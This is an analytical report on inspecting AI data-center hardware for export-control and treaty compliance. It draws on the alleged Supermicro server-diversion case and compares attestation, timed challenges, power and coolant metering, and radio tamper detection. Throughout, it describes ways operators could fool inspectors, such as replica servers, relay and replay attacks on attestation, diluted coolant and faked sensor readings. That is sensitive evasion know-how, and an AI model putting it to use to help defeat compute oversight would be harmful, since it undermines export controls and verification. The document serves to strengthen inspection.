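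Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and Tom's Hardware still described him as one after Sun's plea. No jury has heard the evidence, so the account of the warehouse remains an allegation, although Sun's plea makes its outline more credible.

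### What the visits failed to establish

The visits were supposed to establish whether the declared servers were present and genuine. If the prosecutors' account is right, a visitor who counted the boxes and read every serial number would have found nothing missing, even though the real machines were in another country. An auditor who compares serial numbers with sales records can catch a number that is missing or appears twice, but not a sticker that someone has moved to a different object. Attestation is meant to close this gap, but it works only if the chip is switched on.

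The replicas did not work, so switching on a sample of the servers would have exposed them. Opening a lid might have been enough, but neither release describes what was inside the replicas.

Other parts of the alleged deception had little to do with hardware. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could reach, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data center space. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors claim that one of Supermicro's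 auditors was away enjoying himself at Company-1's expense during another inspection, in which case a better test of the servers would not have helped.

Reviews of paperwork did no better. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal Supermicro investigation in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. The alleged scheme was already running by then. Whether any of the 11 sales went to Company-1 does not appear to be public. A second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, but the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies.

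Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors published the images. The visitors seem not to have seen these preparations. Footage from the month before a scheduled inspection may likewise show preparations that an inspector arriving on the day would miss, but it is only useful if the inspector can get it and has reason to trust that nobody has edited it.

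### How far the case applies to a running rack

The case involved unpowered, boxed servers in a warehouse. The indictment names H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, and nothing in the public account suggests that the replicas imitated complete liquid-cooled racks. The same deception would be harder with an NVL72 in a working data center.

Power is the most obvious difficulty in faking a hall of AI racks. Fifty GB200 racks under load need about 6 MW for the racks alone. A connection of that size is harder to fake than a lease because it involves a utility, transformers and a monthly bill, all of which an inspector can ask the utility about. Most of the power has to leave as heat in the coolant, so if the pipes are cold or the liquid is not moving, the racks are not doing what the operator claims. An inspector can also query each tray's management controller, and an empty shell would not reply.

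None of this is conclusive. An electric heater draws power and warms water just as a chip does, so power and temperature readings show only that something in the rack is using energy. The operator also controls the equipment that carries the trays' replies. Still, to fake all of this, the operator would have to build an elaborate imitation of a working machine and keep it consistent across several instruments. That would cost far more than a metal case with the right label and involve more people who might talk.

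Smaller deceptions would be about as easy in a running rack as anywhere else. If an operator removed and sold four of the 72 accelerators, the rack would still draw power, warm its coolant and answer queries. The missing 6% of its load is probably less than the normal variation between a busy hour and a quiet one. Coolant flow also would not reveal that someone had altered a chip or replaced it with a weaker model.

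An operator with one real hall could also show it to two sets of visitors under two company names, or keep a rack running until the inspection ends and then ship it. A full rack is harder to move discreetly than a boxed server, but not so much harder that inspectors can rely on it. The alleged manipulation of people would work in any building.

A simpler way to evade inspection is to keep the equipment in its boxes. Every rack spends some time in storage before installation, so an inspector who finds crates cannot treat them as proof of a violation. The sensible response is to record boxed equipment as unverified and return when it is running. Months in storage would also be a warning sign, because few buyers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on accelerators and leave them idle.

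### What government officers do on a visit

The December 2025 visit was an end-use check, the US government's main form of on-site inspection for enforcing export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these checks on all kinds of goods, either before shipment to see whether the buyer is reliable or afterward to see where the goods went.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The report gives no separate figure for AI hardware. Export control officers, who are stationed at US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks.

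*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a news report on a congressional hearing in early 2026, quotes Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove as saying that the bureau had "only 11" of these officers conducting checks overseas. A summary of a bill on congress.wiki gives the same number for 2025. If both figures are right, each officer carried out nearly 150 checks a year, or about three a week, in addition to traveling and writing reports. At that pace an officer could count boxes and read labels, but would struggle to watch a technician withdraw, drain and open even one compute tray per visit.

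The bureau may get more staff. The bill would station at least 20 officers abroad, and the bureau has asked Congress for money to add 40, along with engineers and technical specialists to support its investigations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The engineers could matter as much as the extra officers if the bureau wants to inspect the inside of a liquid-cooled rack. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. Demand for checks may grow too. The rule that took effect in November 2026 also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related buyers, according to Holland & Knight.

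The most detailed public account of how the checks work is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). It covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so its figures are not about AI servers, but the procedure is the bureau's general one. A specialist in the United States picks a shipment. The bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a date through the embassy. An officer then visits the goods at their final destination, collects evidence and recommends a rating:

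- *Favorable* means that the buyer is using the goods in line with the license and US rules.
- *Unfavorable* means that there are signs of a violation, such as goods going to another user or place.
- *Unverified* means that the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the company refused access or nobody could establish where the goods were.

According to the Inspector General, the officer confirms that the goods "can be accounted for" and that the buyer is using them as intended. This does not specify whether the officer must see a server running, open it, or do more than match serial numbers. The Inspector General also found that the bureau had not documented its process or written detailed procedures for the checks, so two officers visiting the same warehouse might reasonably examine different things. Specialists chose shipments by different methods, and one searched back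 12 months while another searched back five years. In some cases supervisors never received the officers' evidence, so they could not have noticed if every photograph showed a closed box.

Advance notice is probably the weakness that matters most for a deception like the alleged one. Some warning is hard to avoid because officers on foreign soil need the host government's cooperation. But an inspectorate can announce only the site and date, then choose the rack and tray on arrival, so the operator has to prepare every unit, not just the ones it expects to show.

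The bureau's agents also visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but public accounts of that visit do not appear to describe which components they examined.

Even less public information exists about visits by manufacturers. Supermicro's audit of Company-1 is the clearest public example, and it became public only because of the criminal case. No maker of AI hardware appears to publish how many customer sites it audits, what its staff check or how often they find a problem. A manufacturer has some advantages as an inspector, because it knows what its own product should look like inside and can check serial numbers against factory records. But its sales staff may want the audit to go well, as the allegations against Liaw and Chang suggest.

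### The risk of disturbing a rack

To check more than the labels, an inspector has to handle equipment that the operator would prefer to leave alone. Pulling out a tray interrupts the work running on its accelerators. The operator will also worry about whether the tray's blind-mate connectors will rejoin properly when it goes back in.

No operator appears to have published a leak rate for trays in GB200 or GB300 racks, or a count of trays that failed after technicians removed and reinstalled them. General uptime figures for a cooling system would not be a substitute, because they mostly cover hours when nobody was touching the trays.

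The manufacturers' precautions, such as leak sensors and spill kits, show that leaks are possible but not how often they occur. Lenovo's recommended stock of spare trays does not indicate a failure rate either, because it might cover a month of failures or a year of them, depending on how fast replacements arrive.

Even a rough estimate of how often withdrawing a tray causes an accident would help in negotiating an inspection. Suppose each withdrawal independently has a probability *q* of causing a leak or damaging a connector. If an inspector pulls all 18 compute trays in a rack, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − (1 − *q*)^18. If *q* is 1%, the chance is about 17%, and most operators would refuse. If *q* is 0.1%, the chance is a little under 2%, which operators might accept with compensation.

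Operators could estimate *q* from repair logs they probably already keep. If technicians had withdrawn 300 trays without an accident, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) would put *q* below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that *q* is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accident-free withdrawals. An inspectorate could ask for these logs before agreeing on how many trays to withdraw, though an operator who disliked inspections would have an incentive to exaggerate the damage.

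Connector wear is a slower problem. Manufacturers normally rate a connector for a certain number of matings, or times it can be joined and separated before its performance may decline. Ratings for the coolant and backplane connectors in these racks do not appear to be public. Pulling the same tray twice a year for five years would add ten matings, which would be negligible for a connector rated for hundreds but significant for one rated for a few dozen. Random selection would spread the wear, since most trays would come out less often than that. Dirt or a scratch from a single careless insertion is probably the greater danger, because it can put a whole tray out of use.

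### One failure and the failure rate

If the allegations are true, the Supermicro case is enough to show that counting boxed servers and reading their labels can mislead an auditor, even when the equipment is worth billions of dollars. Inspectors who still relied on labels alone would be ignoring a known way to cheat.

One case cannot establish how often such checks fail, and the government's own statistics do not help much. Of the 676 checks in the Inspector General's audit, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Any successful deception is among the 544 and cannot be distinguished from an honest result, so the published totals would be the same whether officers missed ten violations or 100. If every unfavorable rating was correct, missing ten would mean they failed to notice about a fifth of the violations they could have found, while missing 100 would raise that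 share to nearly three-quarters.

Court cases are also a skewed sample, since they include only schemes that somebody discovered, often because the schemes were large or left records. An operator who carefully replaced a few chips in a running rack would be less likely to appear in an indictment, and honest sites that passed a check do not appear in one. Measuring a failure rate requires testing inspectors on equipment whose condition the organizers already know, with some units altered and others unaltered.

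## Checks that work on a running rack

An inspector can check a rack without removing any trays by using the power, network and coolant connections it needs to run. These checks carry no risk of a spill or a scratched connector. But most of the evidence passes through equipment that the operator controls, and no single check settles all four inspection questions.

| Check | Are the declared units present? | Are they genuine? | Has anyone added or rewired anything? | Has anyone altered a chip? | Interruption |
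|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, but not necessarily in this rack | Yes, if nobody has copied the keys | Only among parts that can sign | Firmware only | Little or none |
| Timed challenges | Yes, if every accelerator answers at once | Reveals weaker chips | Hardly | Hardly | Minutes to hours |
| Power metering | Reveals large shortfalls | No | Reveals large additions | No | None |
| Coolant heat balance | Reveals large shortfalls in a rack, single accelerators in a tray | No | Reveals large additions | No | None, or minutes under a set load |

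### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a pair of matching keys. The chip keeps the private key inside itself and signs with it. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but the public key is no use for making one. The exchange has six steps:

1. The inspector's computer generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes.
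3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce together.
4. The inspector checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one just sent. A recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong number.
5. The inspector checks the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, and each certificate in the chain vouches for the next, starting from the manufacturer's own.
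6. The inspector compares the hash with the manufacturer's reference value for genuine firmware, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the comparison can run either in NVIDIA's cloud or in a local program. An inspector would probably prefer the local program, but the certificates and reference values still come from NVIDIA. A US export officer may accept that, but a Chinese inspector under a treaty would have to trust an American company not to issue a false certificate. An American inspector checking Huawei chips would have to trust a Chinese company in the same way.

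According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes not just a pass or fail but also the hardware model, an identity number for the device, the driver and firmware versions, and whether the chip's debugging functions are on. An inspector can match the identity numbers with the declared inventory, which is much better than reading stickers.

### What current racks can sign

NVIDIA already offers routine attestation for accelerators through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the operator's servers collects the signed evidence and sends it to NVIDIA, daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports this on Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, including those in GB200 and GB300 racks. The service is optional and customers install it themselves, so a treaty or license would have to make it compulsory. NVIDIA's documents are not entirely consistent, since *GPU Claims* still describes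 one check as accepting only two older generations of chip. That line is probably outdated, but an inspectorate should try the procedure on a real rack before relying on it.

Switch trays have more parts that can sign. For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA lists the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the startup firmware of the tray's own processor and both NVLink switch chips. A separate security chip signs for the software that starts the operating system. With a login from the operator, the inspector can request most of these signed statements through the management controller, which has its own network port.

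The management controller only passes on the other parts' signatures. It can delay or withhold them, but it cannot forge them because it does not have their keys. However, the inspector has to supply the nonce. On one of the two routes NVIDIA describes, the nonce is optional, and the controller generates one if the request omits it. An operator who controlled the management controller could then reuse an old nonce and replay the answer that went with it.

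The network cards can also sign statements. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several generations of adapter, including both kinds in a GB200 compute tray. A full set for one rack would therefore be 72 statements from accelerators, 108 from network cards and 54 from switch trays. NVIDIA's instructions for the management controller apply to the switch tray, so before relying on the inventory from a compute tray's controller, an inspector would want a demonstration that this controller can also prove which firmware it runs.

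### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature does not show where the chip is, and none of the fields in NVIDIA's list gives a location. In a relay attack, the operator's software could forward the nonce from the compute tray to a genuine accelerator in another country and return that accelerator's signature, which would pass every check.

The time an answer takes gives only a rough limit on how far away the chip is. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so an answer with a 10-millisecond round trip could have come from up to 1,000 km away. NVIDIA has developed an optional location check, but PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes it as indicating the country. That would help against smuggling but would not show which rack a chip is in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,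 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location as a separate mechanism with its own research questions.

An inspectorate can stop an operator from counting the same chips twice by challenging every declared hall in the same minute. Two halls declared to hold 3,600 accelerators each must then return 7,200 different identity numbers. The accelerators that respond could still be in a third, undeclared hall.

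Attestation also reveals only some of the hardware beside the chip. NVIDIA's list has an optional field for the links between an accelerator and its switches, and NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool for multi-GPU systems that attests the accelerators and then the switches, then checks that they connect to one another as expected. This would expose some rewiring among the parts that sign, but an undeclared network adapter with no key would not appear in the results.

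NVIDIA's engineers do not regard this as solved. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented Vera Rubin as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, meaning that its protected mode covers the whole rack. Two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), gave a talk five months later. The talk's summary still lists binding separate parts into one trusted system, so that nobody can relay or substitute them, as one of the challenges they had encountered.

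A valid signature also doesn't rule out a stolen key. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated some attestation schemes, and an operator has that access every day. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that NVIDIA's protected mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. The hash also covers only firmware, so somebody who changes a circuit on the board without changing the firmware will get a clean result.

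Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls the existing technologies a patchwork and wants to extend them to whole data centers, together with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Those seem the right priorities for these racks, because attestation is the best available evidence that an accelerator is genuine, but someone must separately confirm that it is in the room.

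### Timed challenges

A small security circuit can produce a signature, so a valid signature is weak evidence that the rest of the accelerator is there and working. An inspector can test whether it is by setting a task that only a complete accelerator could finish in time.

To test the memory, the inspector fills it with random data, which no program can compress, and then asks for the contents of random addresses. An accelerator with less memory than declared has to fetch the missing data from elsewhere, so it answers late. Monfared and colleagues propose a related test in which the accelerator hashes a large block of data, which takes longer if the block is outside the accelerator's own memory.

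The copper backplane complicates this because it lets an accelerator use a neighbor's memory over NVLink, which is slower than using its own but far faster than using a drive or another rack. Filling all 72 accelerators' memories at once is therefore safer, since none then has spare room for another to use. The inspector also has to account for the host processors' memory.

If each accelerator has about 200 GB of memory, the rack's accelerators hold 14.4 terabytes, which an inspector with one 100-gigabit connection could fill in about 19 minutes. By NVIDIA's parts list, each compute tray also has four 3.84-terabyte cache drives, or 276 terabytes for the rack, which would take about six hours to fill over the same connection. Several connections in parallel would shorten both times. It would be quicker to have the accelerators generate the data from a short seed, but a cheater could then store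 only the seed and recalculate each answer, so the calculation has to be slow enough that recalculating would miss the deadline.

Computation challenges measure how fast an accelerator works, and Monfared and colleagues describe three kinds. The first is a search puzzle, where the accelerator tries random inputs until the hash of one falls below a target. The second is a chain of squarings where each step needs the previous result, so extra chips cannot finish it sooner. The third is multiplying two very large matrices, which is the main computation in AI models and uses the accelerator's specialized circuits.

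In each case the inspector generates a fresh challenge, starts a clock, checks the answer and subtracts the known network delay. After many rounds, the inspector compares the average time with a limit. If the average exceeds the limit, the accelerator is weaker than declared, busy with something else, or absent.

Matrix multiplication seems the most practical test for these racks. It takes nearly the same time on every run, whereas the time to solve a search puzzle depends on luck, and even the average of 100 rounds is typically off by about 10%. The inspector can also check the answer without repeating the whole calculation, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers. For matrices with 50,000 rows and columns, that takes roughly one 17,000th of the work.

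An accelerator must be idle for a fair test, since a chip using half its capacity for a customer's job will appear to have only half its real capacity. Testing all 72 accelerators for ten minutes uses 12 accelerator-hours, and doing so once a month would take up about 0.02% of the rack's time. The lost time may be much greater if the rack is part of a larger training run. If the other 49 racks in a hall of 50 have to wait, the same test takes up 600 accelerator-hours. Inspectors could reduce this loss by testing during planned maintenance, but the operator would then know when to have everything in place.

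These tests work well for checking whether the declared capacity is present, provided that all accelerators respond at the same time. Otherwise one accelerator could respond for two. The tests can also expose a chip that is weaker than its label claims, but a chip stronger than declared can be slowed down to pass. An added adapter or altered firmware would probably not affect the times.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results. Monfared and colleagues intend their measurements to work even if both the host computer and the accelerator are untrustworthy, but they offer them as rough indicators, not proof. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, object that such tests run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. An earlier scheme, *SAGE* (2022), tries to address this by having the accelerator compute a checksum of the program it is running.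 Altering the program either produces a wrong checksum or makes the computation measurably slower. But *SAGE* keeps its clock in a protected area of the host processor, which also belongs to the operator. An inspector would do better to keep the clock on a separate device plugged into one of the rack's front ports.

### Metering the power

Power meters can stay outside the operator's electronics. In a GB200 rack, cables carry alternating current from a power panel to the power shelves, and an inspector can clamp a current sensor around each cable without disconnecting it. Together, the sensors measure the current drawn by the whole rack. Metering a single tray is harder because the tray plugs straight into the bus bar, leaving no cable to clamp.

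Most published experiments concern what an accelerator is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an external probe to record the current to a single H200 accelerator ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognize from the step that updates the model's parameters.

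Those recordings came from one accelerator with a probe on its own supply. At the cables feeding a GB200 rack, the currents of 72 accelerators are combined, and the power supplies have already smoothed out the fastest changes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the harder case of one meter for a whole facility, but it uses a mathematical model that assumes the power reaches the meter unchanged. An inspector measuring from outside a rack should therefore not expect 97% accuracy.

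Operators may also disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which also uses measurements from an H200, cites a data set in which training is hidden inside declared inference. Kimpson and colleagues analyze how much computation an operator could hide this way, assuming that the meter is perfect and the declared work really ran. Even then, the inspector does not know how much energy each operation used, because that depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format, where the data sits and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator chooses.

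Their bound has two parts. In the first, *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. *E* is the uncertainty about overhead such as fans and idle power, and *C* is the number of operations the machine could do at full speed. The energy budget then allows hidden work of up to

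*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*r*₃ + *E*/(*r*₃*C*)

as a fraction of capacity. To take invented numbers, suppose the declared work uses half the machine, its operations cost between 0.6 and 1 unit of energy, and hidden ones cost at least 0.5. The operator can run the declared work at the cheap end, let the inspector assume the expensive end, and spend the difference on hidden work equal to 40% of capacity, before counting any overhead.

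The second part is time, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. An A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an operator who declares 16-bit work and runs the hidden work in 8-bit can do as many operations in half the period as the declared format would allow in all of it. The bound is the smaller of the two parts.

Using measurements from A100 accelerators, Kimpson and colleagues find that, in the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. With all the extra restrictions they consider, including the inspector's ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound falls to 0.059. A power meter alone is therefore poor evidence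 of how much computing took place, but it becomes useful when the inspector has other information.

A power meter is best at detecting large hardware changes. A rack that draws 60 kW under full load when it should draw 120 kW is obviously missing something. An added adapter that draws a few watts would be indistinguishable from normal variation in the rack's power use.

### Measuring the heat in the coolant

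Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, so an inspector can use the coolant as a second power meter. The formula is

*Q* = *m* · *c* · Δ*T*

where *Q* is the heat carried away each second, *m* is the mass of coolant flowing each second, *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and Δ*T* is the difference between the outgoing and incoming temperatures.

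Parker describes the coolant for Vera Rubin as 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze. Warming a kilogram of this mixture by 1 °C takes about 3,900 joules. If a rack puts 120 kW into its coolant and the temperature rises by 10 °C, the flow must be 120,000 ÷ (3,900 × 10), or about 3.1 kg per second. The figures in this example and those that follow are calculated, not measured on a rack.

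One accelerator that uses 1.2 kW accounts for 1% of that heat. Suppose the inspector's flow meter is accurate to 1% and each of the two thermometers to 0.1 °C. If the errors all go the same way, the thermometers add 2% to the flow meter's 1%, and the result is off by 3%. That is 3.6 kW, the heat from three accelerators, so the inspector could fail to notice that three were missing.

The same instruments would work much better on a single tray. At the 6.3 kW that Patel and colleagues estimated for a compute tray, a 3% error is about 0.2 kW, while a missing accelerator lowers the total by 1.2 kW. With the flow unchanged, the coolant would warm by about 8 °C instead of 10 °C. But the tray plugs directly into the manifold at the back, so there may be no hose for a clamp-on flow meter, and the inspector might have to use the manufacturer's built-in sensors.

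An inspector could get around this by having the operator load one accelerator at a time while measuring at the rack. An extra 1.2 kW warms the full flow by only 0.1 °C, but constant errors cancel out when the inspector compares the readings before and after. Repeating the step several times would make the change easier to distinguish from random fluctuations. The load could be the same matrix multiplication that serves as a timed challenge. If the answers come back at full speed but the coolant does not warm up, the accelerator doing the work is probably somewhere else. Measuring both timing and heat would make a relay much harder, though an operator could still put a heater in the slot and switch it on with each challenge.

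The inspector should also test a sample of the coolant, because plain water carries about 7% more heat per kilogram than the 25% glycol mixture. An inspector who assumed 25% glycol when the loop contained water would underestimate the heat from a 120 kW rack by about 8 kW, the output of seven accelerators. An operator could therefore hide extra hardware by diluting the coolant, or hide the removal of accelerators by adding glycol.

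Inspectors can also compare the heat carried away by the coolant with the electricity the rack draws. In a fully liquid-cooled rack, the two should match almost exactly, apart from heat that escapes through the cabinet walls. If eight square meters of outer surface are 10 °C warmer than the room, this loss is about 0.8 kW, less than one accelerator draws. A larger gap might mean that the rack has a second power supply or coolant path, or that one of the meters is wrong. To hide the gap, the operator would have to falsify both readings consistently.

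Racks with some air cooling are harder to balance because warm air leaves through many openings at different speeds and temperatures. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, 18 kW of the 136 kW goes into air. If an inspector could measure that part only to within 20%, the uncertainty would be 3.6 kW, plus any error in the coolant readings. The GB200 rack has the same problem, and its power supplies are also air-cooled. Vera Rubin has no fans, so it should be easier to balance.

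Anyone planning to rely on this method should first try it on a rack with a known number of accelerators missing. The test should include changing workloads, because metal and liquid take time to warm up, so readings taken too soon after a change will not balance.

### Who controls the sensors

Operators already collect most of these readings from the management controllers, the coolant distribution units and the accelerators themselves. Inspectors could easily read all of them over the network, but the operator controls the software that delivers them. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator can fake the power readings from an NVIDIA accelerator or replay old ones, and Monfared and colleagues make a similar point about its activity counters. An unsigned reading from the operator's own controller is therefore only a claim until the inspector confirms it with a separate instrument.

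NVIDIA has published the code of the program that collects readings for Fleet Intelligence, so anyone can study it, but an operator could run a modified copy. The accelerator's signature would protect the firmware measurements from such a copy. The temperature and power figures sent with them would be unprotected unless they were signed too. Even signed readings could be false, because someone could warm a temperature sensor by hand.

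Inspectors can bring instruments that do not depend on the operator, including current clamps for the power cables, an ultrasonic flow meter that straps onto a coolant hose, and thermometers for the supply and return pipes. These instruments need calibration certificates, and seals if they stay in place between visits. The inspector also has to trace the pipes and cables, because even an accurate meter misses coolant that bypasses it through a second hose. Inspectors can use a network tap to look for undeclared data connections, but they need radio, impedance or X-ray methods to find small additions inside a tray.

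Equipping every rack this way would be expensive. The inspector could instead take the operator's readings for all racks and attach instruments to a few, chosen on the day. If the two sets of readings agree for those few, the inspector has some reason to believe the operator's other readings for that day. Agreement is weaker evidence about the months between visits, when the operator could go back to sending false figures.

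Operators will worry about what the instruments reveal, because a sensor fast enough to distinguish training from inference may expose details of a customer's work. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. The heat balance needs only one reading a minute, so an inspector who only wants to know whether the hardware is there can agree to use meters too slow to capture such details.

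## Laboratory tests of finding changes without opening the tray

An operator could hide an undeclared network adapter inside a compute tray. Attestation, timed challenges and the heat balance would probably all fail to detect it, because it has no key to sign with, does not slow the accelerators down and draws only a few watts. To find changes this small without opening the case, researchers have tried sending radio waves through it, measuring the electrical behavior of its circuit boards and taking X-rays. Each method compares a new measurement with an older one, or with a measurement of another unit that the inspector trusts.

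None of the radio experiments described here used a liquid-cooled rack, and the impedance research is about circuit boards and chips. Applying either to a GB200 tray is therefore guesswork, though partly guided by physics.

### Radio fingerprints of a server

Inside a metal case, radio waves bounce off the walls and off every part in between, and the echoes add up differently at each frequency. A receiving antenna therefore picks up a pattern of strong and weak frequencies that depends on exactly how the contents are arranged. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, use this pattern as a fingerprint. They put two antennas inside a case, recorded the signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, and compared each later recording with the first. If the strength at one frequency was *a* in the first recording and is *b* now, the difference at that frequency is

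*d* = 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²)

This is 0 when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 when one is far larger. A doubling gives 0.2. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

To imitate tampering, a robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the radio detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. The harder test used a Dell PowerEdge 2850, an air-cooled server 9 cm high, with its fans running. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 positions while the processors cycled between idle and full load. With no false alarms, the laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions, depending on the time. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

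Those results depend on two choices. Staat and colleagues set the threshold just high enough that none of the normal readings would trigger an alarm, which guaranteed no false alarms in that data, but another ten days of readings might have produced some. They also excluded a part of the server where components block the antennas' signals. That part had 53 of the lid's 170 usable holes, and if the radio had missed every needle there, it would have detected only about two-thirds of the needles overall. More antennas could cover that area.

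Before the test, the researchers accounted for ordinary fluctuations by taking 300 readings under varying load and discarding the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Without this step, the effect of a busy processor was harder to distinguish from that of a needle.

A compute tray is harder to check than this server because it is only half as high. Staat and colleagues warn that radio is insensitive within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls, which is nearly 4 cm at 2 GHz and 0.8 cm at 9 GHz. In a tray 4.4 cm high, nothing is more than 2.2 cm from the lid or the floor. By that rule, frequencies below about 3.4 GHz would be of little use anywhere in the tray. Even at 9 GHz, the sensitive layer would be the middle 2.7 cm, where the cold plates take up much of the space. A device under a cold plate or on the underside of a board would probably go undetected. Higher frequencies would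 help, and Staat and colleagues note that radio chips working above 20 GHz are becoming cheap.

Fans also interfere with detection. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, repeated the needle test on a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. With 7 GHz of bandwidth, they detected every insertion. Radio regulators may not allow such a wide signal, so they also tried a band only 20 MHz wide. With the fan off, they missed about 24% of insertions and had no false alarms. With the fan on, 83% of normal readings caused false alarms. When they raised the threshold to stop these, they missed 77% of insertions.

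To address this, they put a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, inside the case and searched for the combination that kept the signal steadiest while the fan ran. With the original threshold, this cut false alarms to 2.4% and missed insertions to 20%. In a hall with 900 compute trays, checking each tray once would still produce about 22 false alarms, and someone would have to pull out and open each of those trays. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave long-term stability to later work, so the false-alarm rate might be higher a month after the reference measurement.

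Vera Rubin's trays have no fans, so they would avoid the disturbance that caused the most trouble in the desktop test. A solid front panel would also keep radio signals in and interference out better than one with air openings.

Someone first has to open each tray to install the antennas. Staat and colleagues kept their measuring instrument outside for convenience, but say a real system would need it inside, where the system could also protect it. An operator might reasonably object to having a radio transmitter in every tray.

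### When the operator is the suspect

Staat and colleagues designed their system to protect a computer's owner from intruders. When the monitor detects tampering, it signals the computer to delete its secrets. But in an inspection, the suspect owns the computer and controls its power supply. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. If inspectors followed that rule, they would have to take a new reference measurement after every repair that required a shutdown.

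The operator could also try to cancel out the signal change that reveals tampering. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider an attacker who has built a copy of the case, knows how a needle changes the signal, and transmits an opposite signal into the receiver. The reflector panel makes this harder, because the attacker needs to know its settings to calculate the opposite signal. With a bandwidth of 320 MHz, an attacker who had to guess the settings escaped detection less than 10% of the time. This defense works only while the inspector keeps the settings secret from the operator.

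Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, assume from the start that the two sides distrust each other. Their method monitors a whole room:

1. The inspector installs antennas and 20 motorized metal mirrors in the room, and the parties seal it.
2. The inspector turns the mirrors to random angles, records the radio response, and repeats this many times. The list of angles and responses stays secret.
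3. The inspector leaves and later sends the operator one set of angles from the list. The operator has to set the mirrors, measure the response and return it within a short time.
4. The inspector compares the answer with the recorded one and deletes that entry, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

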